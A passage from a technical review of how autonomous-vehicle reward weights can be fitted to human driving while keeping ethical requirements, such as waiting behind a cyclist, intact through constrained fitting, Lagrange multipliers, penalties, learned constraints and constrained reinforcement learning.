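The penalty lowered the harmfulness score by up to 6.5 points compared with plain alternation, and it lowered accuracy on the user's task by at most 0.4 points. The convergence proof requires a sufficiently large ρ and applies to a compromise between the two objectives, but an ethical constraint with a fixed margin allows no compromise. In the cyclist example with contrary recordings, adding this penalty to the performance stage (with ρ = 1 and the likelihood averaged over scenes) slows the growth of e from 4.47 to about 0.33 a round but does not stop it.

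### What the loop needs in order to work

Alternation works when some pair of weights satisfies the constraint and is also stable under the performance fit. The simplest way for engineers to bring this about is to fit the performance weights without any type of scene in which drivers often broke the ethical requirement. Removing the cyclist scenes from the second mixture above leaves only the empty-road recordings, and the process settles at once. The engineers lose some information about how people drive near cyclists, but they had already decided not to follow it.

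The list of required choices must also include choices that limit how high e can go. In the earlier example with a braking feature, drivers' strong dislike of needless braking made the car pass close even with e/p held at 3. The loop corrects this by raising e to 19.85. But if stopping takes as much braking as waiting, any e above 19.63 makes the car stop in the road. Unless "follow the cyclist rather than stop" is also on the list, the ethical stage will fix the close pass but make the car stop in the road. With both requirements on the list, the engineers would find that no e satisfies them at a margin of 0.4. Without a margin, only values of e between 18.85 and 19.63 satisfy both.

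A stopping rule should refer to the car's choices as well as to the weights. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses two stopping rules to adapt an existing robot policy to a person who takes over whenever the robot does something unwanted. An inner loop adjusts the reward and the policy in turn until the gradient for the reward is small. An outer loop collects more interventions until the person takes over less often than a chosen threshold. The equivalent for the driving reward would be to stop when every required choice still ranks first immediately after a *performance* stage. This test would never succeed on the contrary recordings, so the engineers also need a maximum number of rounds. They should treat steadily growing weights as a sign that the recordings contradict the requirement.

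### Starting from a hand-made cost

Researchers had fitted driving costs in stages before 2023. For *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) recorded 13 people driving a modified golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. They extracted more than 25,000 short trajectories from over 120 kilometres of driving. They then used maximum entropy to train a neural network to turn laser measurements into a map with a cost for every spot around the vehicle.

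Training on the recordings corrected the network only near places where someone had driven or where the planner had searched for a path. To cover the remaining areas, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, first trained the network to reproduce a hand-made cost map of the whole area, then refined the network on the recordings. The hand-made map treated a spot as blocked if the laser points there differed too much in height. It was cautious and often wrong, as it could block slopes and underpasses that a vehicle can use and could mark stairs as passable.

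On the test recordings, the typical distance between predicted and actual paths was 0.286 with the hand-made map, 0.218 with a network trained only on recordings, and 0.182 with a network trained in both stages. The two-stage network was also better than the recordings-only network at rejecting artificial paths that led to a collision. In example scenes, it marked slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. These scenes are the main evidence for the gains on rare obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not count successes over a larger set, so it is hard to know how general the gains are.

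The second stage could overwrite the first, and for slopes it needed to. It should not overwrite an ethical requirement, which should hold even when drivers contradict it. A starting value also matters less in a linear reward than in a neural network. A linear maximum-entropy fit with a penalty on large weights ends at the same weights wherever it starts, so the starting value of e has no effect on the result if the fit can change e and runs to the end. Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped the second stage early, which helped the network generalise, but for an ethical weight, stopping early would only limit the erosion described earlier.

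They also considered keeping the hand-made cost and learning only a correction to it, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) does. In its toy example, a car gets −1 near an obstacle and 10 at its goal, and a learned reward adds whatever else good driving requires. MEReQ similarly learns only the difference between the person's reward and the one behind the original policy. Both keep the original reward in the sum, but the sum itself doesn't stop the learned part from outweighing it. For example, a correction of +1.5 near an obstacle would turn the toy car's penalty into a bonus. Keeping a hand-made ethical term and learning the rest therefore has the same weakness as freezing e.

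### Settling the ethical part last

Other researchers begin with the performance reward and bring in ethics afterwards. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the designer write a reward for the task alone. Their method then compares the agent's choices with recorded human behaviour and adds a correction H:

- H = −c_n · D if the agent takes an action more often than people do, and people almost never take it
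- H = +c_p · D if the agent takes an action less often than people do, and people usually take it
- H = 0 in all other cases

D measures how much the agent's choice probabilities differ from people's in that situation, and c_n and c_p set the strength of the correction. Unlike a frozen ethical weight, the correction adapts because D depends on the agent's current behaviour. It grows when the task reward pulls the agent away from what people do and shrinks as the agent comes closer.

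Wu and Lin tried the method on two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car on a busy road lost 20 points for a collision and gained 0.5 for driving straight. Its reward did not account for injured cats lying in some lanes. With the correction, the car hit far fewer cats, and neither its total reward nor its number of collisions changed significantly. In the second, the car had to drive through the positions of elderly people stranded in traffic to pick them up. With the correction, it rescued many more of them but earned slightly less reward.

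The human behaviour in these tests was synthetic. In the task with the cats, it came from a rule that avoided cats first and other cars second, so the data was bound to agree with the ethical requirement. Wu and Lin assume that most people act ethically in normal circumstances. This is doubtful for overtaking, because about 60 per cent of the urban passes in the Austrian measurements were closer than the law now allows. If 80 per cent of drivers pass a cyclist closely and the threshold for "usually" is 75 per cent, the correction rewards a close pass whenever the car makes one less often than people do. The method would then reinforce the habit that the engineers wanted to exclude. They can avoid this by taking the ethical part from required choices.

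Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, do something close to this. They fix the weight on the agent's own goal at 1 and rank the values the agent should respect. They then compute every policy that could be optimal under some positive weights and pick the one that best follows the ranking. Finally, they solve for weights under which this policy beats each of the others by a small margin. They prove that suitable weights exist for any problem with finitely many states and actions.

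Their example is a car on a small grid with pedestrians and bumpy ground, where safety ranks above comfort and comfort above arrival. The calculation gave weights of 1 for arrival, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety ranks highest but has the smallest weight, because a weight only has to be large enough to produce the right choice, given the size of the penalties it multiplies. The policy with these weights scored 6 on arrival and lost nothing on safety or comfort. A policy that pursued only arrival scored 10 but lost 20 points on safety and 7.5 on comfort.

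The guarantee holds only for the arrival weight used in the calculation. If a later fit raised that weight from 1 to 5, the policy that pursued arrival alone would score higher again, so the order of the stages matters. In the cyclist example, engineers can fit p = 4.91 on the empty road, set e = 8.36, and finish in a single pass. This works even with the contrary recordings, where they fit p = 2.31 without an ethical term and then set e = 4.47. The car waits, and the weights don't grow because nobody fits p again. However, the engineers can no longer claim that p is the best fit to the recordings once e is in the reward.

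Other methods with this order include *MORAL* (2022), which learns several reward functions from demonstrations and then asks people to compare behaviours to decide how to combine them. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) starts from existing scores for usefulness and safety. It calculates how much weight safety needs for the model to meet its safety limits, then trains the model once on the combined score. It avoids repeated rounds partly because alternating updates can converge poorly when each stage passes inaccurate information to the other.

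### Staged training since 2023

Developers who train driving planners in stages now often train for safety in the second stage. In *ExploreVLA* (2026), a planner first imitates recorded driving and then improves by reinforcement learning. In three example scenes, the imitation-trained planner hit a vehicle, passed dangerously close to pedestrians or ran a stop sign, and the second stage corrected each fault. *DriveDPO* (2025) adds safety-oriented training, whereas a method from around the same time focused on human driving style without explicitly considering safety. Training for safety last prevents style training from undoing it, unless developers add another round for comfort or progress.

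*CARE-Drive* includes such a round and gives its progress bonus only to trajectories that pass the safety checks. To test the bonus, its developers froze other parts of the planner and continued training for five epochs with and without it. The benchmark score was 88.84 with the bonus and 88.74 without it, and doubling the bonus lowered the score to slightly below 88.74. The difference is too small to show much about the bonus's value, though the safety condition is a sensible way to add a progress stage late. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* limits its second stage differently, by comparing only the quarter of candidate trajectories closest to what the human driver did. This keeps the planner near human driving, including any human habit of passing too close.

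None of these projects estimates ethical weights for particular road users and then refits performance weights around them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation or test of the procedure Evans and colleagues proposed. The closest later work on dilemma cases is by Mbrice and colleagues, whose study does not cite the 2023 chapter. Their system takes over only when braking can no longer prevent a collision, so it has no performance weights to refit.

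Before combining the reward learned from human raters with the basic safety reward, Mbrice and colleagues standardised the learned values and limited them to between −3 and 3, which kept the learned part from growing out of proportion. They also alternated between training the reward model and training the driving policy. They first updated the reward model after every 10 rounds of policy training, then after every 50 to reduce overfitting, but the learned reward still overfitted.

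## Fitting under explicit ethical constraints

Alternating between stages failed on the contrary recordings because each performance stage could break the requirement that the previous ethical stage had restored. Engineers can prevent this by fitting all the weights in a single problem:

maximise J(w) = average of log P(human choice) − λ‖w‖²

subject to w · f(required) ≥ w · f(rejected) + m, for every rejected option

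The first line is the likelihood that Huang and colleagues used for highway drivers, averaged over the scenes. The second line contains the inequalities that come from required choices. The computer looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable among those that rank every required choice first by the margin m. As long as the options have fixed features, each inequality has a straight boundary, so the problem stays convex, and the order of stages cannot affect the result.

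### The cost of a constraint

Take the contrary recordings, in which 80 per cent of drivers passed close to the cyclist, and keep e at 3. With a margin of 0.4, the required choice gives

0.4 · 3 − 0.6p ≥ 0.4, so p ≤ 1.33

The unconstrained fit was p = 4.31. The likelihood rises all the way from 1.33 to 4.31, so the best admissible value is 1.33.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
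|---|---|---|
| p | 4.31 | 1.33 |
| Modelled probability of a close pass | 80% | 40% |
| Average log-likelihood per scene | −0.500 | −0.833 |
| Best-scoring option | Pass close | Wait |

The constraint worsens the fit by 0.333, which means that the model assigns the recorded choices a probability 28 per cent lower, on (geometric) average, than without the constraint. Bringing the two options to a tie accounts for 0.193 of this difference, and the margin accounts for the other 0.140.

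The loss of fit under a constraint measures how far the required behaviour departs from what drivers did. It doesn't measure lost time, discomfort or danger, and a large loss is not a reason to reject a requirement that people adopted because drivers pass too close. But if most of the recorded drivers waited and the constraint still makes the fit much worse, the engineers should suspect an error in a feature or in the required choice.

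Although the constraint holds, the model still gives the close pass a probability of 40 per cent, and a planner that drew its actions at random from the model's probabilities would pass close that often. The constraint concerns only the ranking, so the engineers have to pair the fit with a planner that always takes the best-scoring action. To make random choice acceptably safe, they would need a much larger difference in score. Limiting close passes to one encounter in a thousand, for example, would require a difference of 6.9, about 17 times the margin used here.

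The joint fit can give a better result than alternation even when alternation converges. On the earlier mixture, in which one scene in ten has a cyclist and 80 per cent of drivers pass close, alternation settled at p = 8.60 and e = 13.90, while the joint fit gives p = 4.91 and e = 8.36. The joint fit satisfies the same constraint by the same margin, exactly matches how often drivers take the faster option on an empty road, and has an average log-likelihood of −0.262, compared with −0.321 for alternation. Alternation does worse because its performance stage holds e fixed and raises p to offset it, whereas the joint fit can adjust both weights together.

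### Two ways to compute the fit

Projected gradient ascent takes an ordinary gradient step on the likelihood. If the step leaves the admissible region, the computer moves the weights to the nearest admissible point and continues from there. In the contrary case with e = 3, starting at p = 1 with a step size of 1, the first step leads to p = 1.27, which is admissible. The second leads to 1.51 and the third to 1.57, and the computer moves p back to 1.33 after each. The weights have stopped changing, so the fit is complete.

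With several weights and many inequalities, finding the nearest admissible point is itself a small optimisation problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend projection when solving this problem takes little compute, as it should for a driving reward with a handful of weights. Projection keeps every intermediate result admissible, so engineers can stop the fit early without breaking a requirement.

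The other method puts a price μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each constraint. Call the amount by which a constraint fails its shortfall, which here is 0.6p − 0.8. The computer maximises

average log-likelihood − μ · (0.6p − 0.8)

and then updates the price:

μ_new = max(0, μ + step · shortfall)

The price rises while the constraint fails and falls, though never below zero, when there is room to spare. With a step of 0.1 and a complete refit of p at each price, the contrary case develops like this:

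| Round | Price μ | p | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.31 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 2.83 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 2.21 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.353 | 1.65 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0.399 | 1.33 | 0 |

Waiting ranks first from round 4, when p falls below 2, but the full margin holds only in the limit, so stopping early is riskier than with projection.

The final Lagrange multiplier for a constraint is the rate at which the likelihood falls as the required margin grows. A multiplier of about 0.4, for example, means that raising the margin from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the likelihood by about 0.004 per scene. If the fitted reward already exceeds the required margin, the multiplier is zero. Engineers who fit under fifty required choices can use the multipliers to see which ones conflict with recorded driving and how strongly.

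Projection is rarely practical for large neural networks. Developers often use fixed penalties instead, but Ramirez and colleagues recommend multipliers as a reasonable first choice. Updating the multipliers added about 5 per cent to the training time in one of their tasks and under 2 per cent in another. However, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that the method is sensitive to the multipliers' starting values and that the multipliers can oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the updates when this happens.

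### Why the scale needs a rule

The calculation above held e at 3. If both weights can change, the contrary recordings determine only the combination 0.6p − 0.4e. The pair p = 100 and e = 151 gives the same probabilities as p = 1.33 and e = 3, and it satisfies the same margin of 0.4. But the larger weights weaken the protection, as they did during alternation. An error of 0.003 in measured closeness is enough to make the two options tie, compared with 0.133 when e is 3.

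Projection doesn't solve this, because the result still depends on the starting point. Starting from p = 1 and e = 3, it ends at p = 1.23 and e = 2.85, and starting from p = 5 and e = 9, it ends at p = 5.23 and e = 8.85. A small penalty on large weights does select a single pair, p = −0.46 and e = 0.31, but the negative p lowers the reward when the car makes progress.

Holding e at 3 avoids these results but worsens the fit on other recordings. On the empty road, p would have to reach 4.91 to match the drivers' consistency, but the constraint limits it to 1.33. The model predicts that 69 per cent of drivers take the faster option, when 95 per cent did. The constraint appears to worsen the fit by 0.213 per scene, although no cyclist is present.

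A better rule expresses the margin as a share of e:

0.4e − 0.6p ≥ 0.133e, which simplifies to e/p ≥ 2.25

Both weights can now grow to match consistent drivers, while the tolerance for errors in closeness stays at 0.133. For the recordings with one cyclist scene in ten, the fit gives p = 4.03 and e = 9.07. It predicts that 92 per cent of drivers take the faster option on an empty road, so the stronger protection makes the fit describe ordinary driving slightly less accurately. If every recording is contrary, this version shrinks both weights towards zero, and the engineers must still set a scale by hand.

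### Penalties and priors

Many developers would replace the constraint with a penalty, c · shortfall, and choose c themselves. This can work for a convex problem, since Ramirez and colleagues prove that with the right coefficient, the constrained solution is among the best solutions to the penalized problem. That coefficient is the final Lagrange multiplier. In the contrary case with e = 3, any c above 0.399 keeps the car waiting by the full margin. With c = 0.2, the fit gives p = 2.68 and the car passes close.

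The penalty coefficient must exceed the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which the engineers don't know before they fit and which changes with the data. If they sum the log-likelihood over scenes instead of averaging it, the multiplier grows with the number of scenes, to about 40 for 100 scenes and 400 for 1,000. A penalty coefficient of 100 would protect the cyclist with 100 scenes, but with 1,000 it would let p rise to 3.41, and the car would pass close. Adding more recordings of the same kind can therefore remove the protection, even if the ethical requirement and its coefficient stay the same.

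Squaring the shortfall makes the penalty smoother but weaker near the boundary. With a penalty of ½ · shortfall² on the average likelihood, the car waits, but the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.08. With half that penalty, the car passes. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) describes a related weakness when several constraints compete. A squared penalty has no effect on a constraint that already holds, so the other constraints can push it back into violation.

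Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 or more. With multipliers, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid reached the target. Accuracy was then 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. More generally, they object that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a stated constraint is visible. They accept that penalties suit preferences, which makes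 them reasonable for comfort but not for a required choice.

Driving research has long used penalties by default. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) set the weight on keeping a safe distance far above the weights on speed, headway and effort, and described the result as a soft constraint. They also prevented the simulated driver from making some lane changes, because this eliminated clearly undesirable behaviour better than penalising it did.

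A Bayesian prior expresses the requirement as a belief about the weights before anyone looks at the recordings. Suppose the engineers keep e at 3 and give p a bell-shaped prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every contrary scene pulls p upwards, even though p = 2, the value at which the car starts to pass close, is ten standard deviations away. After about 139 scenes p exceeds 1.33 and the margin is no longer intact, and after about 556 scenes the car passes close. A prior of this shape suits an uncertain estimate, which more data should correct. An ethical requirement needs a prior that gives zero probability to every inadmissible weight, which is equivalent to the hard constraint.

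Hard constraints on the weights are also limited, because they cover only the comparisons on the list. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two routes. The shorter one earns 10 but leads through a place that the expert avoids, and the longer one earns 9. A penalty of 1.1 on that place lowers the shorter route to 8.9, so the longer route scores higher. If the longer route earns only 8.8 in a new setting, the shorter one scores higher again. A constrained fit still produces a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness whenever a new scene offers more progress than any scene on the list.

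### Requirements that conflict

Sometimes no weights satisfy every inequality. Suppose people require the car to wait behind the cyclist and also to keep moving slowly along the street with five people around it. With e = 3 and a margin of 0.4, the first requirement holds only if p ≤ 1.33 and the second only if p ≥ 4.75. Projection then has no admissible point to return to, and the multipliers grow without limit. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier growing this way is a useful sign that its constraint can't be satisfied.

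Engineers can add slack, which lets each constraint fall short by some amount and penalises the shortfall. The result depends on the form of the penalty. Minimising the sum of the two shortfalls gives p = 1.33, so the car waits behind the cyclist and stops in the street. This outcome follows from p having a coefficient of 0.6 in one inequality and 0.4 in the other, and has no ethical basis. Minimising the sum of the squares gives p = 2.38, at which the car violates both requirements by passing the cyclist closely and stopping in the street.

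Ranking the requirements avoids such compromises. The computer first satisfies the most important one, then comes as close as it can to satisfying the next, and only then fits the recordings. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) tested this in a small driving simulation. A car drives round a closed track, and a pedestrian may suddenly appear on a crossing. One constraint limits the car's total acceleration, and the other requires it to brake hard enough to stop in time. When the pedestrian appears late, the car can't satisfy both.

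Andrews and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a simulated driver who brakes with varying force. To rank the constraints, they kept the penalty parameter for pedestrian safety constant and shrank the one for acceleration towards zero during training.

| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The imitated driver | 18% |
| Trained with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Trained with both constraints at equal priority | 14% |
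| Trained with pedestrian safety ranked first | 0% |

When the two constraints had equal priority, the network broke both, though less than the driver it imitated did. The proof that the ranking works assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not one, so the only evidence that the ranking works for networks is this one simulation. The constraints also applied to the network's actions rather than to the weights of a reward. The convexity assumption holds for a linear reward with fixed options, so the ranking should work at least as reliably there as it did for the network.

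Andrews and colleagues also argue against simply discarding the recordings in which the constraints conflict, because these show how an expert behaves in critical situations. The argument applies to the cyclist scenes that the engineers had to leave out for alternation to work. A constrained fit can keep these scenes and use them to help set the weights on steering and braking, while the constraint protects the cyclist.

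Rejecting a *required choice*, by contrast, changes what people have asked for. It makes sense if they withdraw the choice after seeing the conflict, but a new feature is often the better remedy. If closeness counted only the nearest person, continuing along the street would score 0.4p − 0.1e. With e = 3 and a margin of 0.2, any p between 1.25 and 1.67 would satisfy both requirements, although the reward would ignore the other four people.

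### When the planner looks ahead

All these calculations give each option fixed features. In a planner that looks several steps ahead, the value of waiting now depends on what the car does next, and this depends on the weights. Take p = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of two steps, and let the car choose again after waiting once. The advantage of waiting now over passing now is

−0.6 − 0.05e when e is below 1.5

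−1.14 + 0.31e when e is above 1.5

The formula changes at e = 1.5 because a car with a smaller e would wait for one step and pass close at the next. The closeness of both actions would then count against it, so raising e makes waiting less favorable. Above 1.5, the car would keep waiting, and raising e makes waiting more favorable. Waiting ranks first only when e exceeds 3.7.

A method that follows the local slope can therefore go the wrong way. Starting at e = 1, it will reduce the shortfall by lowering e to zero, although the solution is above 1. Engineers can start from several values or scan the whole range, which is practical for two or three weights but soon takes a lot of computation with more.

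This is a two-level problem, in which the upper level chooses the weights and the lower level finds the best driving policy for them. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, treat ordinary reward fitting as a problem of this kind. Older methods solved the lower level completely after every change to the weights. Zeng and colleagues instead improve the policy by one step, generate a trajectory with it, and change the weights according to how its features differ from those of a recorded trajectory. The policy must adapt faster than the weights, or the comparison uses outdated behaviour. They prove that the method converges, and that for a linear reward any point where the exact gradient is zero is a global optimum.

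That guarantee covers the likelihood alone. Required choices add conditions on the policy itself, and the two-step example shows that these need not be convex. Zhu and Boedecker (2026) note in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* that two-level problems are in general very hard to solve exactly, even when every function in them is convex. Required choices also produce upper-level constraints that depend on the lower-level solution, which most gradient-based tools don't support. Zhu and Boedecker's software does support them. It replaces the lower-level problem with the equations that its best solution must satisfy, then solves a series of approximations. However, the lower-level problem has to be convex, and steering around people usually isn't, because averaging a path that passes a cyclist on the left with one that passes on the right gives a path that hits the cyclist.

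More practically, engineers can fit the weights on complete trajectories with fixed features, run the planner with those weights, and add any trajectory that scores higher than a required choice to the list of rejected options. They repeat these steps until the planner produces no new violation. This procedure is not guaranteed in general to find the best weights, but each constrained fit is convex.

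### Learning constraints from driving

Other research learns constraints from behaviour. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from constrained inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward under constraints that somebody has already chosen. Fitting a reward under explicit ethical constraints is of the second kind. The driving results so far concern learned constraints, and no published study appears to have fitted a driving reward under inequalities derived from required ethical choices.

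*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced the basic method, which assumes a known reward and looks for the bans that would make the recorded behaviour most probable. Suppose a driver can wait, pass a cyclist at 1 metre or pass at 0.2 metres, that all three score the same, and that nobody in the recordings passed at 0.2 metres. Without a ban, each recorded choice has a probability of one third. Banning the closest pass raises this to one half, so the method infers that ban. It can't infer a ban on passing at 1 metre if even one recorded driver did so, because that recording would have a probability of zero.

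For this reason, the method is unsuited to finding ethical requirements that drivers often break. For example, a hard limit inferred from the Austrian overtaking measurements would be far below the legal 1.5 metres. Methods for soft constraints limit an average instead of banning anything, so they tolerate some violations, but they would still set the limit according to what drivers do.

The opposite error occurs where recordings are sparse. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) learned reward weights and shared bans together from 20 trajectories on a six-by-six grid. Half came from a simulated traveller who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly banned the water but also banned several harmless squares that neither traveller had visited. In traffic, a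 manoeuvre may likewise be rare because it is forbidden or because drivers seldom need it.

In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) applied constraint learning to real traffic. They trained a model on drone recordings of urban intersections to score each small movement, with low scores for movements typical of human drivers. A planner then had to keep this score below 0.05 and obey several hand-set limits, including a minimum distance of 10 metres to the vehicle in front. They tested the method without retraining on 348 trajectories from roundabouts and 1,047 from motorways. The violation rate for the learned constraint was 0.00 per cent in both settings. For the constraint listed as "collision", which corresponds to the minimum distance, the rate was 4.70 per cent on roundabouts and 4.58 per cent on motorways.

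The planner had zero violations of the learned constraint because Geng and colleagues built it to satisfy that constraint. They present this result as evidence that the learned rules transfer to new roads, but it shows only that enforcement worked, not that the constraint captured what matters for safety. The violations of the distance limit are more informative because they occurred while the learned constraint held everywhere.

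Learned constraints may be more useful where a rule is hard to write down. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the example of tailgating, since experts can demonstrate safe following more easily than they can define it. Yang and Sibai use demonstrations to train a classifier of safe and unsafe states, then use the classifier's labels to train a filter that corrects unsafe actions.

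Most such methods also need examples of unsafe behaviour, or a simulator in which to produce it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by starting from safe expert demonstrations and generating similar trajectories that would have earned more reward. A good expert would have taken these trajectories if possible, so the method treats them as evidence of a constraint. In simulated robot control tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings.

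Inferring constraints from demonstrations depends on knowing the reward. If a driver slows down behind a cyclist, a ban on close passes is needed to explain the behavior when the reward puts a high weight on progress, but not when it puts a high weight on the cyclist's safety. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that most methods therefore assume the reward is known. Engineers who are still fitting the performance weights can't make that assumption.

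## Keeping ethical requirements outside the weighted sum

A reward fitted under ethical constraints is still a weighted sum, so enough extra progress in a new scene can outweigh the cyclist's safety. Some researchers avoid this by never adding progress and ethics together. Evans and colleagues did so for dilemma cases, where a separate rule picks the action, and other designs extend the separation to all driving. Such a design solves the fitting problem if the required choice stays the same when someone later changes the performance weights.

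### A limit on expected cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent earns reward for progress and comfort, while a separate signal, the cost, measures risk to people. Training looks for the policy π that achieves the

maximum of J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J is the expected total reward, D is the expected total cost, and η is a limit that the engineers set.

In the cyclist example, let progress be the reward and closeness the cost. Stopping has a progress of 0 and a closeness of 0, waiting has 0.4 and 0.1, and passing close has 1.0 and 0.5. With closeness limited to 0.1 per encounter, the car waits whether p is 1 or 4.91, because multiplying every reward by p does not change which permitted policy earns the most. The consistent drivers on the empty road, who made the car pass close when e was fixed at 3, therefore do not change its choice here.

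However, the limit applies to an average. If η is 0.2, the best policy is to wait in 75 per cent of encounters and pass close in the other 25 per cent, which brings the average closeness to 0.2. Averaging over all driving weakens the limit further. If there are nine empty-road scenes for every scene with a cyclist, a car that always passes close averages 0.05, so even a limit of 0.1 allows it. The engineers would have to lower the limit to 0.01 to make the car wait every time.

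The limit could instead apply to each encounter rather than to the average. Suppose the car can also pass at a moderate distance, with a progress of 0.6 and a closeness of 0.3, and the limit is 0.3. A limit on each encounter selects the moderate pass. A limit on the average selects a coin toss between waiting and passing close, which has the same average closeness and a progress of 0.7. No weighted sum selects the moderate pass either, because e/p would have to be below 1 for it to beat waiting and above 2 for it to beat the close pass. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states more generally that trying different weights can find only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge of what is achievable on average. It also warns that a plot of average reward against average violations cannot distinguish an agent trained on averages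 from one trained on single episodes.

### EthicAR

The most direct test of a cost limit in driving comes from Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. Their system, EthicAR, has two levels. A learned policy chooses a target speed, a lateral position and a planning time of up to two seconds, and conventional controllers turn these into smooth motion. The reward covers speed, progress, jerk and arrival. The ethical cost is separate:

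J_ethic = ω_B · J_B + ω_E · J_E + ω_M · J_M

All three terms start from the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause, and a person's risk is the product of the two. The Bayes term J_B is the average risk of everyone involved, including the vehicle's occupants. The equality term J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin term J_M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Geisslinger's planner uses the same three principles, but Li and Okhrin gave each a weight of 3.33 and did not use survey answers.

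Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. Suppose the occupants' risk is 0.01, a cyclist's risk is 0.05, and the greatest possible harm is 0.3. With a power of 1, the terms are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, and the cost is 1.23. Halving the collision probability by keeping more distance lowers the cost to 1.12. Halving the harm by slowing down lowers it to 0.62, because risk falls along with harm. These weights therefore favour slowing down over moving away. That might be a good policy, but the preference results from the scales of the terms.

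Cyclists get no extra weight, but the harm model still tends to protect them because it uses each party's change in speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes about 17 times as much as the car's.

Li and Okhrin trained the agents in a simulator on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 75 others. They set cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0, and enforced them by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training. Because the cost was usually close to zero, they also made the agent revisit stored moments where its predictions of reward or cost had been most wrong. A "selfish" version of the cost counted only the risk to the vehicle itself. The comparison agents each lacked one component, had the ethical cost as a penalty in the reward, or had no ethical cost. The table gives average risks, with a cost limit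 of 0.6 for the constrained agents.

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost limit, without the selective replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Cost limit, without the network's memory of past steps | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Full EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Full EthicAR, ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |

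The full system did best, but the table does not show that a limit is better than a penalty. Without either the memory or the selective replay, the agent with a limit did no better than the agent with a penalty. The penalty agent also had no separate cost for the replay to use, and Li and Okhrin reported only one penalty weight, so a different weight might have done as well as the full system. The risk to others also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.074 for the full system and 0.135 for the penalty agent.

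One test scene closely resembles the cyclist example. The vehicle follows a cyclist on a two-lane road while congested traffic fills the opposite lane. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. The agent without an ethical cost overtook with a small gap, and so did the two incomplete constrained agents, although both had trained with a limit. In another scene, a car merges from the right into the vehicle's path. EthicAR let it in despite having legal priority, while the agent without an ethical cost and the one without selective replay both hit it. Training with a limit therefore does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it. In the training runs that Li and Okhrin plotted, only the full system kept its cost within the limit of 1.0.

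Li and Okhrin also conclude that consideration for others makes the vehicle itself safer. The ethical version had a lower risk to itself than the selfish one at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but a higher risk at 1.0 (0.031 against 0.025). In November 2025 they revised the paper and renamed it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. In the revision, they use two benchmarks and five random seeds, and report 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts at matched task success, with comfort within 5 per cent.

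The separation is incomplete, because the reward still contains a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers must also choose the three weights in the cost. Li and Okhrin acknowledge that these weights determine how much each principle counts, and they suggest adjusting them to protect vulnerable road users more. The weights and the limit η also depend on each other, since doubling all three weights has the same effect as halving η. Although the performance weights can no longer cancel the ethical ones, raising the limit still can. If an engineer raises η from 0.6 to 1.0 because the vehicle is driving too slowly, the ethical requirement becomes looser even though the ethical weights stay the same.

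### A moral principle as a condition on the policy

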